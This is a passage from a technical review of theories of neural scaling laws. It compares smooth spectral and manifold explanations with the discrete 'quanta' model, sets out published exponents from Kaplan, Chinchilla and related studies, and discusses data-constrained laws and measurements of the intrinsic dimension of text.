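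Bahri and colleagues tested these predictions with features from randomly initialised ReLU networks, applied to handwritten digits from MNIST. They varied the spectrum by pooling neighbouring pixels to different degrees, and generated the labels with a linear teacher. All four regimes appeared, and the variance-limited exponents did not depend on the pooling. The measured α_D and α_P were both close to α_K. This is a good check of the calculation on realistic inputs, but the labels met its assumptions by construction.

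A harder test used features from EfficientNet-B5, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. Bahri and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to fit the network, took the activations of its penultimate layer, and fitted a linear model to the real labels. They varied the number of randomly chosen features in one set of runs and the number of training images in another, averaging over five random seeds. The two loss curves coincided whether the regularisation was very small or optimal.

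All four regimes were also visible, though with little regularisation the variance-limited exponents differed from 1. Bahri and colleagues suspect that the double-descent peak interfered. The experiment supports the duality for learned features and real labels. Because the features stayed fixed while the linear model trained, the experiment does not show that enlarging and retraining the whole network would have the same effect as adding data.

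### Real labels

The equality with α_K depends on the teacher weights being even across the modes, and the weights of real labels may not be. If their squared weights fall as i^(-b), every term in the tail sum gains a factor of i^(-b) and the exponent becomes α_K + b. For moderate b, the change is the same for data and parameters, so α_D and α_P can remain equal to each other while differing from α_K. If b is negative, the labels have extra weight on weak modes and the loss falls more slowly.

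The paper's supplement compares teacher labels with real CIFAR-10 labels for three infinite-width kernels and for the features of a trained Wide ResNet. The loss fell faster on teacher labels in every case. For real labels, the weights were roughly even only with the trained features and with Myrtle-10, a fixed kernel that comes from a convolutional architecture and performs well. Even weights can therefore come from training the features or from a suitable architecture. Networks trained in full on real labels had much larger exponents than linear models with fixed features on the same kind of task.

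The spectral method still works for fixed kernels if it includes the labels. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2020), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, found that the test error depends on how much of the true function lies in modes with rank above the number of examples. By measuring this on real data, they predicted exponents of about 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, which agreed well with the observed learning curves. At those rates, halving the error takes about seven times as much data for MNIST and 20,000 times as much for CIFAR-10. Spigler and colleagues still call these exponents rather large, and attribute them to the small effective dimension of the data.

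### Regularisation and noise

Maloney and colleagues' model adds a finite latent space, the set of M underlying variables from which the data come. When P and D are both smaller than M, the loss without regularisation is L(P) / (1 − P/D) if P is below D, and L(D) / (1 − D/P) if P is above D. With 900 features and 1,000 examples, the loss is ten times what the same features would achieve with unlimited data. The examples contain no label noise, so the peak at P = D comes from the student overfitting the randomness in its own features.

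The best amount of ridge regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, removes the peak. Maloney and colleagues found that simulations then closely follow

L(D, P) ≈ L_0 (1/P + 1/D)^α

where α is the α_K of the latent data. With α = 0.5, the model with 900 features and 1,000 examples now has only 1.4 times its unlimited-data loss. This one formula contains all four regimes. When D is much larger than P, it is approximately L_0 (P^(-α) + α P^(1-α) / D), a resolution-limited floor in P plus a variance-limited gap in D. Exchanging the two letters gives the other pair. Maloney and colleagues had solved only the unregularised model exactly. Zhang (2024), in *Full solution to the neural scaling law model*, extended the solution to any amount of regularisation and used it to explain the best choice.

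The formula also implies that features and examples should grow in equal proportion, since for a fixed product P × D the loss is lowest at P = D. Each new example can teach the model about one more latent feature, and the model needs one more parameter to represent it. Evidence from language models is divided. Kaplan and colleagues measured different exponents for data and parameters, while the later Chinchilla study, which trained on more data for longer, found equal ones. (The quanta model predicts unequal exponents.)

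The symmetry between data and parameters also assumes that training reaches the optimum. In the dynamical model of Bordelon and colleagues, where training time is limited, making the best use of compute means increasing the number of training steps faster than the number of parameters.

As P approaches M, the loss in the simulations falls below the simple formula's prediction, and subtracting (1/M)^α inside the prefactor L_0 restores the fit. Once either resource exceeds M, the scaling law breaks down. Maloney and colleagues saw no sign of this breakdown in the language models of 2022, and proposed fitting M to larger models to estimate the size of the latent space behind natural language.

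Label noise lowers the scaling exponent. Without noise, the loss is lowest when the model learns as many modes as there are examples. With noise, each learned mode adds an error proportional to 1/D, so learning m modes leaves a loss above the noise floor of about m^(-α_K) + m/D, ignoring constants. The m that minimizes this loss grows only as D^(1/(1+α_K)), and the loss then falls as D^(-α_K/(1+α_K)). For α_K = 0.5, the exponent drops from 1/2 to 1/3, so halving the loss takes eight times as much data instead of four times.

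Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, give the general version, with exponent 2s / (2s + 1/β), where s measures the smoothness of the target relative to the kernel and β is 1 + α_K. (They print the eigenvalues as i^(-1/β), but their results require i^(-β).) At fixed s, a steeper spectrum gives a larger exponent, up to a limit of 1. They call a slowly decaying spectrum redundant, and show that in a mixture of data sources the one with the flattest spectrum determines the exponent. The underlying bias-variance balance is standard for kernel methods. They extend the result to transformers that learn features by assuming that the spectrum keeps a power-law tail within fixed bounds throughout training, which is much of what a theory of such networks would have to explain.

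### When the features change

Maloney and colleagues infer from their model that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws, since random features already produce both the power law and the plateau. Slides from a 2025 talk, *Neural Networks, Scaling Laws and Effective Field Theories*, take the same view of scaling laws at leading order. The argument is convincing for the existence of a power law, but the exponent can depend on whether the network learns features, and even on how the data are preprocessed, as Lavie and colleagues note in their review.

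Fixed random features can also change the exponent. In Maloney and colleagues' measurements, the ReLU layer that extended the power law in CIFAR-10 also slightly flattened the spectrum, which by itself would slow the improvement. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) derives how the eigenvalues decay after data with a power-law spectrum pass through a random projection and a nonlinearity.

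Bi and Calhoun's formula implies that feature learning in a trained network raises the exponent if it steepens the spectrum while the target stays equally smooth relative to the kernel. But the relevant spectrum is then the one that training produces, and predicting it from the kernel at initialisation requires a theory of how the features change.

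## Language models: smooth approximation against discrete quanta

Bahri and colleagues experimented on images and artificial data and tested no language models, although the best-known scaling laws come from text. Text is also a difficult case for a theory of smooth approximation because it consists of discrete symbols. Much of what a model has to learn from it, such as the date of a battle or the plural of "mouse", does not look like a smooth function that more data would sample more finely.

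*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different origin for the power law. It assumes that knowledge comes in discrete units called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. A quantum might be a single fact or a procedure such as addition. The loss falls smoothly because it averages over many abrupt gains.

### From skill frequencies to exponents

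Suppose that predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) calls for at most one quantum, and that the k-th most common quantum is needed with probability

p_k ∝ k^-(1+q)

for some positive q. Networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. If the average loss on a token is b before the network has the relevant quantum and a afterwards, then a network with the first m quanta has the loss

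L = a + (b − a) Σ_(k>m) p_k ≈ a + constant × m^(-q)

This is the same tail sum as for the kernel spectrum, with frequencies in place of eigenvalues. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, m is proportional to P, so α_P = q.

For data scaling, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a fixed number τ of examples involving a quantum before it learns that quantum. A dataset of D examples contains about D·p_k that involve quantum k, so the rarest quantum the network learns, quantum m, satisfies D·p_m = τ. So m grows as D^(1/(1+q)), and α_D = q/(1+q), which is always smaller than α_P. With q = 0.5, halving the reducible loss takes four times as many parameters or eight times as much data, depending on which is the limit.

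Linear models gave α_D = α_P instead. In a linear model, every example mixes all the modes, so each new example constrains all of them, and D examples determine about D modes. In the quanta model, a network learns a quantum only from the examples that contain it, and most new examples repeat common quanta.

A linear model can also have unequal exponents. One example has a feature for each subtask, equal to 1 on that subtask's examples and 0 on all others. Its eigenvalues are the subtask frequencies p_k, so α_K = q. But the model learns only about the subtasks that appear in its D training examples, so α_D = q/(1+q). In an ordinary linear model, label noise also lowers α_D to α_K/(1+α_K). Unequal exponents would therefore be evidence against the ordinary noiseless linear model, but they would not show that skills are discrete.

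### Three published pairs of exponents

Three pairs of exponents for language models can be compared. Kaplan and colleagues published the first in 2020. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the second to the training runs behind the Chinchilla model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed those data from a plot and refitted the same formula to get the third.

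| Fit | α_P | Measured α_D | α_D if the exponents are equal | α_D in the quanta model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.071 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Chinchilla refit, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The quanta model's prediction is closer to the original Chinchilla fit, while equal exponents are closer to the other two. The Chinchilla refit deserves more weight than the original it corrects, and its data exponent is far above the quanta prediction. Taken at face value, the table supports equal exponents.

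These fits do not settle the question, partly because they use different formulas. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a pure power law with no irreducible loss, and leaving out that term makes a curve look flatter. Suppose the true loss is 1.8 plus a reducible part that starts at 1.2 and falls with an exponent of 0.35. Ten times as many parameters lower the total from 3.0 to 2.34, and a pure power law fitted to those two points would have an exponent of 0.11. This may explain much of the difference between Kaplan's exponents and the later ones. And when q is as small as 0.076, the two theories' predictions differ by only 0.005, less than the expected error from the choice of formula.

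Training dynamics could also make the quanta exponents equal. Large language models usually see each example once or a few times, so they may be limited by the number of training steps rather than the number of distinct examples. If learning quantum k takes a time proportional to 1/p_k, the exponent is q/(1+q) as before. If the time grows only as p_k^(-γ), the exponent becomes q/(γ(1+q)), which equals q when γ = 1/(1+q). For q = 0.35, that requires γ of about 0.74. In the artificial task described below, Michaud and colleagues expected γ = 1 but measured 0.81, so a value near 0.74 is quite possible.

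Larger collections of exponents have not settled the question. Michaud and colleagues compared several studies and called the evidence "too messy" to support or contradict their model. They found it intriguing that α_D was below α_P in most cases in a survey of vision and language tasks by Rosenfeld and colleagues. Sharma and Kaplan cite the same survey for the opposite pattern, with α_D slightly larger in almost all cases.

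### A joint law for scarce data

Fitting data and parameters together is a stronger test than comparing two exponents. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for many passes over datasets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 million distinct tokens. For each of the 20 combinations, they tuned the number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay, a penalty that limits overfitting.

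The Chinchilla formula adds a term for parameters to a term for data. It therefore implies that extra data lower the loss by the same amount for every model size. In the experiments, larger models gained more. A law based on quanta allows for this:

L = E + (A/P + B/D^(1/(1+q)))^q

Here E is the irreducible loss, and A and B are constants. This law has one fewer fitted parameter than the Chinchilla formula, yet its typical error was 0.0125, against 0.0265 for Chinchilla. A softened version called SoftQ, with an extra parameter for how sharply one bottleneck gives way to the other, reduced the error to 0.0080. The ranking was the same when Xu and colleagues fitted the laws to the three smaller datasets and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens. It was also the same on another group's data.

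This is good evidence that data and parameters interact, but weaker evidence for quanta. The comparison did not include the formula from Maloney and colleagues, L_0 (1/P + 1/D)^α, which also couples the two resources and has equal exponents. Both quanta-based laws assume the relation α_D = q/(1+q), so a good fit does not test that relation separately.

The fits also show how much an exponent depends on the formula. From the same 20 losses, the Chinchilla formula gives exponents of 0.52 for parameters and 0.29 for data, with an irreducible loss of 2.11. The quanta law gives 0.14 and 0.12, with an irreducible loss of 0.23. The 0.23 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments and seems very low for text, which is often unpredictable.

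SoftQ also predicts that the gap between the loss and its floor closes as D^(-0.70) at fixed model size and as P^(-0.80) at fixed dataset size. The variance-limited theory predicts 1/D scaling and, for deep networks, an exponent of 1/2 or less in parameters. SoftQ's exponents don't clearly contradict the theory, since none of the 20 runs had far more examples than parameters or a network width much larger than the dataset size. But anyone using SoftQ to extrapolate into those regimes is assuming a different law from the one Bahri and colleagues derived.

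### The dimension of text

The manifold account attributes small exponents to high dimension. If α = n/d with n at least 4, then d must be at least 4/α. Kaplan's exponents therefore imply at least 42 to 53 dimensions, while the Chinchilla refit's exponents imply at least about 11. The formula applies to the reducible loss, so the refit gives the more reliable bound, provided its estimate of the irreducible loss is sound.

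Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension d in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They took 10,000 activation vectors, each from the last token of a different text, and estimated d from the distances between nearest neighbours. In the final layer it was above 90, which satisfies the inequality, but they wrote that they had hoped for equality. When they used the 1,024 tokens of a single passage, d was only about 7. They concluded that one number may not describe the data manifold well, because the manifold's structure depends on the scale at which it is examined.

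Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured much lower dimensions in six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The dimension peaked at 19 to 22 in the middle layers, and a second estimator gave 11 to 17 in the final layer. One of them was GPT-2 small, in which Sharma and Kaplan had found more than 90 dimensions. Sampling probably explains much of the disagreement. Mabrok recorded about 1,800 vectors per layer, from every position in the chosen passages, so a vector's nearest neighbours could come from its own passage.

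Multiplying each measured dimension by a scaling exponent gives the n that the theory would need:

| Measurement | d | n for α = 0.076 | n for α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single passage, Sharma and Kaplan | about 7 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Final layer, Mabrok | 11–17 | 0.9–1.3 | 3.9–6.1 |
| Peak layer, Mabrok | 19–22 | 1.5–1.7 | 6.7–7.7 |
| Separate texts, Sharma and Kaplan | above 90 | above 6.8 | above 31 |

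Mabrok's dimensions are too low for Kaplan's exponent, but with the refitted exponent they imply values of n similar to those for particle collisions. Sharma and Kaplan's figure for separate texts is consistent with Kaplan's exponent, but with the refitted one it would require an implausibly smooth fit. The theory has not had a real test, because the result depends on which measurements are paired.

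Better sampling alone would not solve this. Nearest-neighbour estimates are fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually too low beyond that, as Sharma and Kaplan found on artificial data. The choice of layer matters as well. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, measured 28 models answering multiple-choice questions, and found that the dimension typically rises through the early layers and then falls. Larger models tended to end with a lower dimension. If that holds for ordinary text, it undermines Sharma and Kaplan's assumption that models of every size map the data to a manifold of the same dimension. (Mabrok's six models show no consistent trend with size in the final layer.)

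There may also be no manifold, at least where text enters the network. A model first converts each token into a fixed vector, its embedding. On a d-dimensional manifold, the number of neighbours within a small distance r of a point grows as r^d, so it forms a straight line of slope d on logarithmic axes. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) looked for statistically significant breaks in that line around individual tokens and found them in all four models they tested. The local dimension also varied widely between tokens.

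This is a problem for treating the vocabulary as a smooth surface, but it does not refute the scaling theory. Sharma and Kaplan locate the relevant manifold in the final layer, where each vector reflects the whole preceding text. Mabrok's measurements in the middle and final layers are compatible with a smooth surface. Robinson and colleagues argue that irregularities in the embeddings can carry through to the output of a typical transformer, but they did not measure how this affects a scaling exponent.

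### Do models learn skills all at once?

Michaud and colleagues first tested the quanta model on multitask sparse parity, a task built to satisfy the model's assumptions. The input is a string of bits. One group of bits specifies one of 500 subtasks, and each subtask is to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is odd or even. Since knowing the answer to one subtask does not help with another, each is a natural quantum. The kth subtask appeared with frequency proportional to k^(-1.4), so q was 0.4.

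Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell as a power law. The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the theory predicted 0.29 and the experiment gave about 0.45. Accounting for the faster learning of rare subtasks (γ = 0.81) raises the prediction only to 0.35. The parameter exponent was below q when q was small and above it when q was large. The data exponent was too high for small q. However, the number of subtasks learned grew approximately as D^(1/(1+q)) when the count included those learned after test loss reached its minimum. So discrete skills can produce a smooth power law, but the simple formulas are only approximate, even for a task built from discrete subtasks.

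Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia language models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on each of about 10 million tokens. The loss dropped sharply at one model size for some tokens, but improved at several sizes for most. They call these tokens monogenic and polygenic respectively, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or on many.

The trouble with this reading is that it can fit almost any curve, because enough small steps add up to a smooth decline. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that an underlying smooth process might be the simpler explanation, and say that universal discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. Some curves also depend on the random seed that sets a network's starting point, so a sharp drop in a single series of models may be luck. The 2023 study had only one run at each size.

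They also searched for quanta inside the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those whose losses had similar gradients, on the assumption that similar gradients indicate the same internal mechanism. Many groups made sense, such as one in which the model was continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by the scaling exponent of 0.083.

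Michaud and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.2 or more and regard the result as encouraging. But an exponent of −1.24 means q = 0.24, three times the expected value, and an uncertainty of 0.2 allows values of q from about 0.04 to 0.44. The same method gave an exponent of about −1.1 on sparse parity, where the true value was −1.4. The groups are better evidence that language models have identifiable skills than that the frequencies of those skills determine the scaling exponent.

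### Combining the two pictures

Michaud has since moved towards a compromise. In the essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis* (January 2026), he suggests that kernel spectra may unify the two pictures, and considers a "weak quanta hypothesis" more likely than the full hypothesis that everything a network learns is discrete. The linear model with one feature per subtask shows how a spectrum can fit both pictures. Its modes are separate skills, and its eigenvalues are their frequencies. If the features overlap, each example carries information about many modes, and the model becomes closer to the smooth case.

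Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, derives both regimes from one model of the data. It uses percolation theory, which studies how randomly placed links join points into clusters. Near the threshold at which a giant cluster first forms, there are many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. If each cluster is a subtask and its size determines how often the subtask occurs, this is the quanta picture. Above the threshold, one cluster dominates, and a model learns by approximating a function over that cluster more and more finely, so the exponent depends on the cluster's dimension. Brill tested the theory on artificial datasets from percolation simulations. It is still unknown which regime describes natural text, and the answer could differ between kinds of text.

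The choice between the two theories hardly matters for some practical purposes. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) extend both the quanta model and a linear model with a power-law spectrum to training data from several sources, such as code and books. They assume that the sources share common skills but differ in rare ones, which compete for the network's limited capacity. The network divides its capacity between sources explicitly in the quanta version and implicitly in the linear version, which also adds noise that depends on the amount of data. The resulting laws predicted losses on new mixtures more accurately than earlier empirical formulas, with fewer adjustable numbers. This supports an idea both theories share, that components can be ranked by importance and that their importance follows a power law.

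In Liu's superposition account, interference between features makes the loss fall as 1/width. The account assumes neither a smooth manifold nor skills that are learned all at once. If depth grows in proportion to width, the loss falls with parameter count with an exponent of 1/3, close to the Chinchilla values.

The spectral explanations do not predict which abilities a model will acquire. In Maloney and colleagues' model, random features are enough to produce the power law, so data with the right covariance spectrum could yield the same loss curve without a model learning anything we would call a capability. If the quanta model were true, it would connect the loss curve to specific abilities, because we could forecast when a skill will appear from how often the training text requires it.
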